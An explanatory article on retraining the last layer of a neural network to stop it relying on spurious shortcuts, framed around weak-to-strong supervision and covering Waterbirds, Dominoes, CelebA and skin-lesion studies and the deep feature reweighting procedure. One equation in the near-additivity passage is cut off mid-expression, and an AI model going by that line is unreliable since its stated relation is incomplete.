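# Retraining the last layer of a strong model to avoid a weak labeler's shortcut

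## What is a weak labeler's shortcut, and why retrain only the last layer?

Last-layer retraining is a method for repairing a neural network that bases its predictions on the wrong property of its input. An engineer replaces the network's last layer with a new one trained on a small set of reliably labeled examples, and leaves the other layers unchanged. The method comes from research on image and text classifiers whose training labels were correct but whose training data was unbalanced. It is also relevant to a harder problem in AI safety, where a model is trained on labels from a source less capable than itself.

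A weak labeler is a person or small model whose imperfect labels, called weak labels, serve as training data. The strong student is the more capable pretrained model that learns from them. (A pretrained model has learned from a large general collection of text or images before anyone adapts it to a specific task.) Engineers normally want the best labels they can get, but Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, that people will have little choice but to use weak ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer will be able to judge reliably whether the code is safe to run or follows the user's intentions, so the humans would be the weak labelers.

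A weak labeler's mistakes are more dangerous when they follow a rule, because a student model trained on its labels can learn the rule. If the labeler instead mislabels one example in twenty at random, nothing in the input predicts the mistakes, so a student with enough data tends to average them out.

One source of such mistakes is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which is a property that usually goes with the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. The core feature is the property that does. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that were built to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific metal tokens. The token was the shortcut, and the state of the lungs was the core feature. Text has shortcuts too. In a standard dataset of sentence pairs, where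 the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, words like "never" and "nobody" appear so often in the contradictions that a classifier can score well by looking for them.

### Waterbirds

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues deliberately built with a shortcut in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird, so the bird is the core feature. The background is the shortcut, because 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. The remaining 5% of each have the opposite background.

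A group is all the examples with the same label and the same value of the shortcut. Waterbirds has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, which makes four groups, and its 4,795 training images are spread very unevenly across them.

| Group | Training images | What the background suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | landbird (right) |
| Landbird on water | 184 | waterbird (wrong) |
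| Waterbird on land | 56 | landbird (wrong) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | waterbird (right) |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four counts in an order that would make 3,498 the number of waterbirds on water, which conflicts with the original paper. There, Sagawa and colleagues identify the smallest group, with 56 images, as waterbirds on land. These are 5% of all waterbirds, so the training set has about 1,100 waterbirds in total, and 1,057 is the only count that fits those on water.

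Conflict examples are inputs on which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Here they are the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, 240 in total.

### A labeler that looks only at the background

A labeler could ignore the bird and call everything in front of water a waterbird and everything in front of forest a landbird. It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images, or 95%, but wrong on all 240 conflict examples.

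This labeler's fault shows only when the images are split by background as well as by kind of bird. Its average accuracy is high, and it gets 95% of the landbirds and 95% of the waterbirds right, so someone running an ordinary check would probably miss the fault. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. For this labeler, which relies on the background, it is zero.

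Real networks show a milder form of the same pattern even when every training label is correct. Most training uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the weights that give the lowest average loss over the training data. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a standard image network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds. On new images, it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the rare images without learning a rule that worked on new images like them.

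Weak labels from the imaginary background-reading labeler would make things worse. In the original dataset, 240 correctly labeled images contradict the background rule. After the labeler relabels the set, all 4,795 images fit the rule that water means waterbird. A student that reproduced these labels perfectly would copy the labeler, and its training loss would not show that anything was wrong.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

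Students do not always copy their labelers, though. Burns and colleagues trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones and found that the student nearly always ended up more accurate than the labeler, a result they call weak-to-strong generalization. To measure it, they compare the student with a strong ceiling, which is the accuracy the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is then

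performance gap recovered = (student − weak labeler) / (strong ceiling − weak labeler)

where each term is an accuracy. If the labeler scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of 20 points, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its labeler, and 1 means the weak labels cost it nothing. When GPT-4 learned standard language tasks from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered about half of the gap. On predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

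The measure depends on whether it uses average or worst-group accuracy. The background-reading labeler makes mistakes only on the conflict examples, so any gain over it has to come from them. If the ceiling is the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on correct labels, the gap between the labeler and the ceiling is 2.3 points of average accuracy (95.0% to 97.3%) but 60 points of worst-group accuracy. A student could therefore recover none of the worst-group gap and still have an average accuracy close to the ceiling's.

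Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can outperform its labeler because pretraining has already given the student good internal representations of many tasks, so the labels only have to bring out the relevant one. A shortcut can make the labels bring out the wrong one. Labels from the background-reading labeler bring out the student's representation of the background, since the background fits them perfectly and the bird fits them only 95% of the time. Burns and colleagues warn that a strong model could learn to imitate systematic errors of this kind if they are easy to learn, and that with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation.

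### The representation and the head

The case for retraining the last layer rests on how a classifier divides its work. All the layers but the last turn an input into a list of numbers, its representation. For ResNet-50 the list has 2,048 entries, and it is the network's whole description of the image as far as the last layer is concerned. The last layer, or head, is linear: it multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. For two classes this comes to a single score,

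score = w · φ(x) + b

in which φ(x) is the representation of the image x, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means waterbird, say, and a negative one landbird. A frozen representation is one computed with all the earlier weights held fixed, so that only w and b can change.

A toy example shows how a network can represent the right answer and still output the wrong one. Suppose only two entries of φ(x) matter. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for water and −1 for land. A head with weights of 1 on the bird entry and 2 on the background entry scores a waterbird on land as 1 − 2 = −1 and classifies it as a landbird. It gets both large groups right and every conflict example wrong, just like the labeler that relies on the background. But the bird entry is still correct, so a head with weights of 1 and 0 classifies all four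 groups correctly without any change to the representation.

The remedy looks for that change of weights with a trusted set, a small collection of examples with reliable labels, balanced so that the shortcut does not predict the label. In a balanced version of Waterbirds, half the waterbirds and half the landbirds would stand in front of water. The background entry then gives no help in predicting the label, and a head fitted to such data has reason to put its weight on the bird. The proposal has three steps:

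1. Keep the strong student's representation fixed.
2. Discard its head.
3. Fit a new head to the frozen representation of the trusted examples, using their reliable labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this procedure, called deep feature reweighting (DFR), for networks whose training data is correctly labeled but unbalanced. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds above 90%. They attributed the fault in such networks mostly to the weights the head gives the features, and much less to the features themselves. Pavel Izmailov co-authored both this paper and the first weak-to-strong paper, which cites it. In the latter, Burns and colleagues suggest first training the student on weak labels, because this can make the right answer easier to read from its representation, and then reading it out with a linear method.

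Leaving the other layers alone is also practical because trusted labels are assumed to be scarce. A few hundred of them could hardly teach a network from scratch to tell a pelican from a crow, but they may be enough to determine which of its existing features it should use to classify them.

### What the remedy needs

Retraining the last layer works only if the core feature is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear classifier on the frozen representation can recover it with good accuracy. Researchers call such a classifier a linear probe, and a retrained head is one. A representation can contain the core feature without making it linearly decodable. If we replace the toy network's entry for the bird with one that is +1 when bird and background match and −1 when they do not, the bird can still be worked out from the two entries. But it now depends on their product, so no weighted sum of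 them gets all four groups right, even if the head is retrained on a perfect trusted set.

The trusted labels must also cover conflict examples. On the two large groups of Waterbirds, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background give the same answers, so even reliable labels there cannot distinguish the two. This condition is harder to meet than Waterbirds suggests. The original bird photographs came with species names, and Sagawa and colleagues note that they could balance their held-out images only because they controlled how the images were made. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study weak labels and shortcuts together in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* and observe that in specialized fields such as medicine and law, one usually cannot obtain additional balanced data. The problem is worse for tasks that only a superhuman model can do, because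 nobody will have correct labels for them.

Finally, someone has to know what the shortcut is or have a way of finding it. Sagawa and colleagues knew because they had built it into the dataset, and anyone who knows that the background misleads can look for waterbirds in forests. Someone without that knowledge can carefully label a random sample, but a hundred random images from the Waterbirds training set would contain only about five conflict examples, including on average one waterbird on land. Burns and colleagues describe their setting as a particularly difficult case of removing bias from training data because the bias is unknown. Human labelers may also be unaware of their own shortcut. A person who judges by the background without noticing it will think the labels are correct and have no reason to look for conflict examples.

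## Do frozen features still contain the right answer?

Training on unbalanced data could in principle remove the core feature from a network's representation, and a new head cannot use information that the earlier layers have left out. In Waterbirds, the background alone predicts 95% of the labels, so a network gains little from also representing the bird. Several research groups have measured how much of the core feature remains, but most used correct labels and a biased mix of examples. That is an easier setting than one in which the student's labels themselves follow the shortcut.

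### Waterbirds without the background

Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background agree in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. The 100% version has no conflict examples. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They tested each network twice on the same birds, once with land or water behind them and once against plain grey.

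| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background agree in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Bird and background agree in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Bird and background agree in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that trained without conflict examples got most of its worst group wrong on ordinary images. When the birds were shown against a grey background, it was almost as accurate as a network trained only on such images. The test used the original head, without retraining, so that head must already have given some weight to the bird but more to the background, as in the toy example.

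The correlation causes only part of the damage on ordinary images. The network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds, but its accuracy still fell to 75.2% when backgrounds appeared.

The pattern also holds when the network has to predict the background and the bird is the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network this way on images in which bird and background always agreed. It scored 36.1% on its worst group, but 92.7% when the birds were removed from the pictures. This network relied on the bird, so networks do not simply prefer backgrounds.

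A further measurement suggests why a new head might be enough to fix the problem. The head's raw score for a class, before any conversion to a probability, is called a logit. Kirichenko and colleagues computed the logits for a whole image, for its bird alone and for its background alone, and found that

logit(whole image) ≈ logit(bird alone) + logit

Near-additivity means that the bird and the background contribute almost independently to the score, so a head can reduce one contribution without losing the other. This would not hold if the network mostly represented whether the bird and background match, because neither part alone contains that information.

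### Dominoes and the decoding test

Pretraining could explain the Waterbirds result, since ImageNet contains many birds. The Dominoes experiments avoid this problem because the networks start from random weights.

Each Dominoes image stacks two small pictures. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST collection of digits, and it serves as the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to read. Kirichenko and colleagues used three kinds of bottom half:

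- MNIST-MNIST has a handwritten 7 or 9.
- MNIST-Fashion has a picture of a coat or a dress.
- MNIST-CIFAR has a photograph of a car or a truck.

In training, the top half agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images. The test images are balanced, so the top and bottom conflict in half of them. A ResNet-20 trained at 100% agreement scored 0% on the worst group in all three datasets, which means it relied entirely on the easy digit.

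Covering the shortcut works less well here than it did with Waterbirds. The network can still base its answer on a blacked-out top half, because an image with few white pixels looks more like a 1 than a 0. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe on the features from the network's final convolutional layer, using a balanced set of images, and measured the probe's worst-group accuracy. They compared it with the accuracy of a network trained and tested only on bottom halves, which is about the best one could hope for.

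At 95% and 99% agreement, the probe came close to that ceiling on all three datasets, so one conflict example in a hundred was enough for the network to learn good features for the harder half of the image. At 100% agreement, the probe still did well on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion but failed on MNIST-CIFAR.

### Did the network learn the feature or get it for free?

The good results at 100% agreement are surprising, because a network can predict every training label from the top digit without using the bottom image. One possible explanation is that features learned from the top digit also help classify the bottom image. For example, a detector for curved strokes that helps separate 0 from 1 may also help separate 7 from 9.

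To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a control network on the top halves alone, so it never saw a coat or a car. They then fitted a new head on its features for full Dominoes images. Any accuracy on the bottom half had to come from transfer, meaning the reuse of features learned for something else.

| Dataset | Probe on features learned from top digits only |
|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 92.5% |
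| MNIST-Fashion | 92.1% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 61.4% |

At 95% and 99% agreement, networks trained on full images beat these control figures on every dataset, so they had learned something about the core feature. At 100% agreement, only the MNIST-MNIST network clearly beat its control, with 99% against 92%. A linear classifier could detect coats from the MNIST-Fashion network's features, but it did about as well with features from the control network, which had never seen clothing.

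The MNIST-CIFAR network also did about as well as its control, but its score was only near 61%, and guessing between two classes gives 50%. Its features therefore hold little usable information about cars and trucks, so no trusted set, however large or well balanced, could produce a good last layer from them. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core feature is decodable if the shortcut's correlation with the label is below 100% or if the shortcut and core feature are closer in difficulty than they are here.

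ColorMNIST shows the effect of the correlation in finer steps. The task is to sort digits into five classes of two digits each, and each class usually appears in a particular color during training. The small convolutional network starts from random weights.

| How often color and class agree | Worst-group accuracy, original head | Worst-group accuracy, retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
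| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When color and class are unrelated, ordinary training reaches 94.5%. A retrained head gets within three points of that as long as at least one image in twenty breaks the color pattern. When color and class are fully correlated, a retrained head reaches 77.3% using features from a network whose worst-group accuracy is zero, while guessing would give 20%. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as evidence that the network learned the digits. The Dominoes control gives reason to doubt this, because features learned for detecting color might also contain some information about a digit's shape, and the ColorMNIST results have no such control.

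### Decodable is not the same as used

A linear probe measures what someone with reliable labels could extract from a representation, which can be very different from how the model uses it. The difference was most extreme in the MNIST-MNIST network at 100% agreement, whose own head got every example in the worst group wrong while a probe on the same features was 99% accurate.

Shortcuts can also still be decoded from the frozen features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained probes to predict the shortcut instead of the label. On Waterbirds, a probe predicted the background from a trained network's features with about 91% worst-group accuracy, and training on the task did not make the background consistently easier or harder to decode. A retrained head therefore succeeds by not using the background, even though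 the features still contain it.

The gap between what can be decoded from the features and what the model uses can also widen during training. Izmailov and colleagues found that several training methods had good worst-group accuracy early in training but lost it later. When the researchers retrained the last layers, the early and late versions performed about equally well. The later training had changed the weight on the shortcut but preserved the information about the core feature.

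A successful probe of a strong student is evidence that we could use a trusted set to recover the right answer, but not that the student relies on that answer when it acts or would give it if asked.

### How much comes from pretraining

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much pretraining and training on the task (fine-tuning) each contribute. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to say whether a person is blond. Gender is the shortcut in CelebA, because 94% of the blond people are women and blond men make up 1% of the training set. In every case they fitted the final head to a balanced set of held-out images.

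| How the features were made | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining, then fine-tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet pretraining only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy depends almost entirely on pretraining. A retrained head does little better than chance on the worst group without pretraining, but comes within about four points of the best result with pretraining alone. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size, since 4,795 images are too few to learn good visual features from scratch. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images, a network that starts from random weights does nearly as well as a pretrained one.

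The networks that recognize birds after biased training on Waterbirds may therefore have learned to do so from ImageNet and only retained the ability through the biased training. CelebA is better evidence that biased training can teach the core feature, because fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points over ImageNet features alone.

The same distinction applies to an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, who removed the minority groups before fine-tuning and then fitted a new head to balanced data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% with the original head to 89.9%, only slightly above what ImageNet features achieve without fine-tuning. On CelebA, it rose from 21.7% to 89.0%, far above the 73.1% that ImageNet features achieve, even though the network had seen no blond men during fine-tuning. This is probably because gender alone could not solve the task. The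 training set still contained many women who were not blond, so the network had to learn about hair to distinguish them from blond women.

The text dataset CivilComments comes closer to full correlation. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is any mention of an identity such as a religion or a race. With the minority groups removed, every toxic comment mentioned an identity and no harmless one did. BERT, a pretrained language model, then scored 8.4% on its worst group. Retraining the last layer raised this to 66.5%, close to the 70.1% it reached when the minority groups had stayed in the training data. BERT's pretraining probably explains much of this recovery, because identity mentions alone were enough to predict the labels in the fine-tuning data.

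This dependence on pretraining is partly encouraging for the weak-to-strong setting. If a strong student's features for the task come from pretraining, the student does not have to learn them from biased fine-tuning. But the dependence also means that success on Waterbirds is little evidence of whether retraining the last layer will work on tasks that pretraining did not cover.

### Which networks have better features

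Izmailov and colleagues tested whether training methods designed to protect the worst group produce better features than ordinary training. They fitted new heads to networks trained in different ways, and mainly compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method proposed by Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, so it requires a group label for every training example.

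| Training method | Waterbirds, original head | Waterbirds, retrained head | CelebA, original head | CelebA, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

The two methods are more than 20 points apart on Waterbirds and more than 45 on CelebA with their original heads, but within two points of each other with retrained heads. Across six image and text datasets, no specialized method improved on ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had retrained heads. Izmailov and colleagues infer that such methods mainly improve the last layer's weights and hardly change the features.

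The choice of base model matters more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 236 image networks, with various designs and kinds of pretraining, across four datasets. On three of the datasets, worst-group accuracy after retraining the head rose roughly linearly with average accuracy, and the network's design made no clear difference among networks with similar average accuracy. The fourth dataset contained chest X-rays, and its shortcut was a drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It had no examples of healthy patients with drains, so they could not build a properly balanced set, and retraining helped less.

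Izmailov and colleagues' best network for Waterbirds was ConvNext Large, a convolutional model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with its original head and 97.2% with a new one. A version that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 94%. The larger ImageNet has categories for many of the bird species in Waterbirds, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a network has learned good features.

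Satellite images are a harder test because they look little like the photographs in ImageNet. The task is to classify each image as one of 62 types of building or land use, and the groups are regions of the world. For a ResNet-50, retraining the head raised accuracy in the worst region from 31.4% to 41.6%. The best network reached 50.6%, a record at the time, so a head can be nearly the best possible for its features and still be wrong about half the time.

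### When noise favors the shortcut

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) proves that in a simple model, ordinary training produces good core features only if the labels follow the core feature more closely than they follow the shortcut. The experiments with correct labels leave out this condition, which matters a great deal when the labels are weak.

Their model has a core signal c, a shortcut s and a label y. During training,

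y = c + core noise

s = y + shortcut noise

Core noise is anything that makes the label differ from the core feature, such as an expert's mistakes. Shortcut noise accounts for cases where the shortcut differs from the label. At test time the correlation disappears and s is only shortcut noise. C is the variance of the core noise, and S is the variance of the shortcut noise.

In training, c and s are like two imperfect measurements of y. The best prediction combines them and gives more weight to the more exact one:

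prediction = αc + (1 − α)s, where α = S / (C + S)

The core feature c survives because even a very good shortcut s leaves some error, which the network can reduce by also using c. But the representation can mix the two. If its only entry is the network's prediction from both features, a new head can rescale that entry but cannot separate c from s.

If C is 1 and S is 4, then α is 0.8. To give c its full weight of 1, the new head multiplies the entry by 1.25, which leaves the useless s with a weight of 0.25. If the variances are swapped, so that C is 4 and S is 1, then α is 0.2. The head must then multiply the entry by 5, which raises the weight on s to 4. Either noise from the shortcut overwhelms the retrained head, or the head uses a smaller multiple and captures only part of the core signal.

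In general, restoring c to full weight leaves s with a weight of C/S. The extra noise makes the squared error 1 + C/S times the lowest possible error, or 25% higher in the example with C = 1 and S = 4. Ye and colleagues prove that when C is smaller than S, the error after long enough training is at most 1 + C/S times the lowest possible. When C is larger than S, they prove that retraining must fall short, by an amount that grows with C/S and also depends on the data and the learned weights.

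Waterbirds is on the safe side of this condition, since its labels always match the bird and fail to match the background 5% of the time. The background-reading labeler's labels would always match the background and fail to match the bird 5% of the time. The theorem predicts that training on those labels would damage the features, and that a new head could not fully repair the damage.

The theorem assumes a network with two linear layers, random starting weights and unlimited data, and its result for large core noise applies to representations with fewer entries than the input. A large pretrained model may have enough entries to represent c and s separately. But the preprint, *Freeze then Train* (2022), reports the predicted pattern in image networks too. Ye and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on their own version of Dominoes, varying both kinds of noise from 0% to 20%,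 and fitted a new head before and after this training. Where the core noise was lower than the shortcut noise, training improved the new head's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. As the core noise rose or the shortcut noise fell, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss of 12 points relative to the original pretrained features.

The damage was milder on Waterbirds. Ye and colleagues flipped some labels, which raised the core noise and left the shortcut noise at 5%. With no flipped labels, a retrained head scored 95.0% on the worse of the two backgrounds. With 6% core noise, just past the point where the condition fails, it scored 90.8%. Some of that drop may come from the head itself, because it was retrained on noisy labels too.

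They propose protecting part of the pretrained representation. Their method first finds, without using labels, the directions in which the pretrained features vary most, and freezes them as part of the new representation. The rest then trains on the labels as usual. At 6% core noise on Waterbirds, this brought the score back up to 92.8%. A developer who distrusts the weak labels could take the same precaution with a strong student, since the labeler's errors cannot change the frozen part.

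Theory alone does not settle what a particular network will retain, since two other theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions from different assumptions. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves that ordinary training learns both the core feature and the shortcut. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyzes two-layer convolutional networks and concludes that ordinary training fails to learn the core feature even when the data is fairly simple.

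### Skin lesions and mixed features

Medical images are a more realistic test, and the results are less clear-cut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined retrained heads that classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a colored patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do, so in these photographs a patch always indicates a benign lesion. To build balanced sets, the researchers pasted patches onto some of the malignant images.

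| Group | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining raised accuracy by more than 20 points on malignant lesions without a patch, which had been the worst group. Accuracy fell by almost 17 points on benign lesions without a patch, which became the new worst group. Neither group contains the shortcut, so the change seems partly due to the model becoming more likely to call any lesion malignant. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

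The figures for images with patches may be inflated. The retrained head is much more accurate on lesions with patches than on lesions without them, even though a patch shouldn't make the task easier. All the patches on malignant images were pasted in, and if they look different from real ones, a head could use the patch alone to tell malignant images from benign ones.

Le and colleagues then looked at individual entries of the representation, or neurons, by mapping which parts of an image activate them. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch or the edge of the image. Retraining had set the weights of many patch neurons to zero, but it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one.

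These mixed neurons are a different problem from the near-additive scores in Waterbirds. If one neuron encoded the lesion plus the patch and another encoded the lesion minus the patch, a linear head could add the two and cancel out the patch. But a neuron that switches from the lesion to the patch stops carrying information about the lesion when the patch is present. A head that keeps such a neuron can score well on every group and still be vulnerable to the patch. Le and colleagues warn that their findings on skin images may not extend to other datasets and that the activation maps may be inaccurate.

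### Information that is lost before the last layer

A network's earlier layers may hold information that is missing from its last hidden layer. For example, image networks often judge by texture where people would judge by shape. When the two conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet follows the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset that removes the usual textures, and the figure rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same stylized images gives 81.4%. The frozen features contained some information about shape, but a new last layer could close only part of the gap.

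In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) tried to recover information that the last layer might have lost. They used balanced data to help select the most useful features from all layers of a frozen network, then trained a new linear head on those features.

| Dataset | Head on last layer, worst group | Head on all layers, worst group |
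|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gain is larger than the variation between training runs on CelebA but not on the skin lesions, and the extra layers made results slightly worse on Waterbirds. Hameed and colleagues assume that networks discard useful attributes before the last layer, but these results test that only indirectly, because a head might also improve from having more features to choose from. Most of the features their method selected came from the deeper layers anyway. Reading from all layers takes little compute because the network stays frozen, but it can only recover features that some layer still contains.

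## How does deep feature reweighting retrain the last layer?

If the frozen features contain the core feature, we only need to choose a few thousand weights using a few hundred trusted examples. Kirichenko and colleagues do this with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier. The method's success depends largely on how they select the examples.

### The procedure

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the full, unbalanced training set. This step needs no group labels.
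2. Run held-out images, which the network has not trained on, through it and save the inputs to the last layer.
3. Standardize each of these features by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the held-out data.
4. Build a trusted set by keeping every held-out image from the smallest group and randomly drawing the same number from each of the other groups. On Waterbirds, this leaves about 500 images.
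5. Discard the old head and fit a new one by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes labeled +1 and −1, step 5 chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize

(1/m) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where m is the number of trusted examples, zᵢ is the standardized representation of example i, and yᵢ is its label. The first term is the average loss. An example with a score of 3 on the correct side adds only 0.05 to the sum, while one with a score of 3 on the wrong side adds 3.05.

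The second term is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if using it reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. This limits overfitting, since the 2,048 weights of a ResNet-50's head are enough to fit 500 labels perfectly using accidental patterns. When Le and colleagues reproduced the method, it set 65% of the weights to exactly zero on Waterbirds and 96% on their skin images. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

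Deep feature reweighting tunes only one setting for the new head, the penalty strength λ. It fits heads with seven different values of λ on half of the held-out data, selects the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refits the head with that value on all the held-out data.

Averaging over ten draws recovers some of the information that each draw discards. A head's score is linear in its weights, so averaging the ten heads' weights is equivalent to averaging their scores, and it produces a single linear head. On CelebA, one fit reached 85% worst-group accuracy, and an average of three reached 88.6%.

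### A two-feature example

A small example shows what balancing does to the weights. Suppose that y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and that the representation has two entries, a core feature c and a shortcut s. The core feature is y plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The shortcut equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the other 5%, independently of the noise. All the labels are correct.

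Least squares makes the algebra easier than logistic regression. It chooses weights u and v to minimize the average of (y − uc − vs)². No constant is needed because everything has mean zero. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

u·E[c²] + v·E[cs] = E[cy]

u·E[cs] + v·E[s²] = E[sy]

E means the average over the data. Here E[c²] = 1 + 1 = 2, E[s²] = 1 and E[cy] = 1. The shortcut's average product with the label is E[sy] = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and E[cs] is also 0.9 because the noise in c is unrelated to s. The equations become

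2u + 0.9v = 1

0.9u + v = 0.9

The second equation gives v = 0.9 − 0.9u. Substituting this into the first gives 1.19u = 0.19, so u ≈ 0.16 and v ≈ 0.76.

A conflict example with y = +1 and s = −1 has a score of 0.16(1 + noise) − 0.76, which is positive only if the noise exceeds about 3.7 standard deviations. That happens about once in 10,000 cases, so the head misclassifies nearly every conflict example. It classifies almost all the other examples correctly, so its average accuracy is 95%.

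In a balanced trusted set, the shortcut agrees with the label half the time, so E[sy] and E[cs] are both zero. The equations then reduce to 2u = 1 and v = 0. The new score is 0.5c, which has the correct sign unless the noise pushes c more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction. Accuracy is therefore about 84% on every group.

On unbalanced data, logistic regression relies less on the shortcut than the least-squares head does. With unlimited unbalanced data, it gives the core feature a weight of 2 and the shortcut a weight of log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, and gets about 32% of conflict examples right. On balanced data, its weights are 2 and 0, so it makes the same decisions as the least-squares head.

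If conflict examples still make up 5% of cases after training, the balanced head lowers average accuracy from 95% to 84% under least squares. The drop is this large because the core feature is noisy, and a cleaner one would reduce it. The balanced head has the better average only when conflict examples make up more than about 16% of cases.

### Why held-out data works better

Drawing the trusted set from the training images, which already have labels, can give the head misleading examples. A network trained by ERM can memorize its rare training images, and their features may then differ from those of new images from the same group.

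Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by plotting the features along the two directions in which they varied most. The features of the conflict examples shifted between training and test images, but not between held-out and test images.

Their experiment that left minority groups out of the first stage of training supports the same conclusion, because the network had not seen the minority examples before its head was fitted. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments was more than 8 points higher than with reused examples, but on Waterbirds it was almost the same.

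### Why discard examples instead of weighting them?

Subsampling seems wasteful. The alternative is to keep all the examples and either draw those from small groups more often or multiply their losses by a larger number. In the two-feature example, giving each conflict example 19 times the weight would produce the same averages as a balanced set, and so the same head. With unlimited data, weighting and subsampling are equivalent.

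Subsampling and weighting can give different results when the representation has many features and the trusted set is small. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) simulated a task with a core feature, a shortcut and 1,200 noise features. An ordinary classifier used the shortcut for the large groups and the noise to memorize the small ones. Subsampling led it to use the core feature. Weighting also worked, but only if training stopped early, because worst-group accuracy fell as training continued.

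Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) offer a theoretical explanation in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* When a linear classifier can fit every training example, long training without a penalty tends toward the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Only the most extreme examples determine its position, so multiplying losses does not move it.

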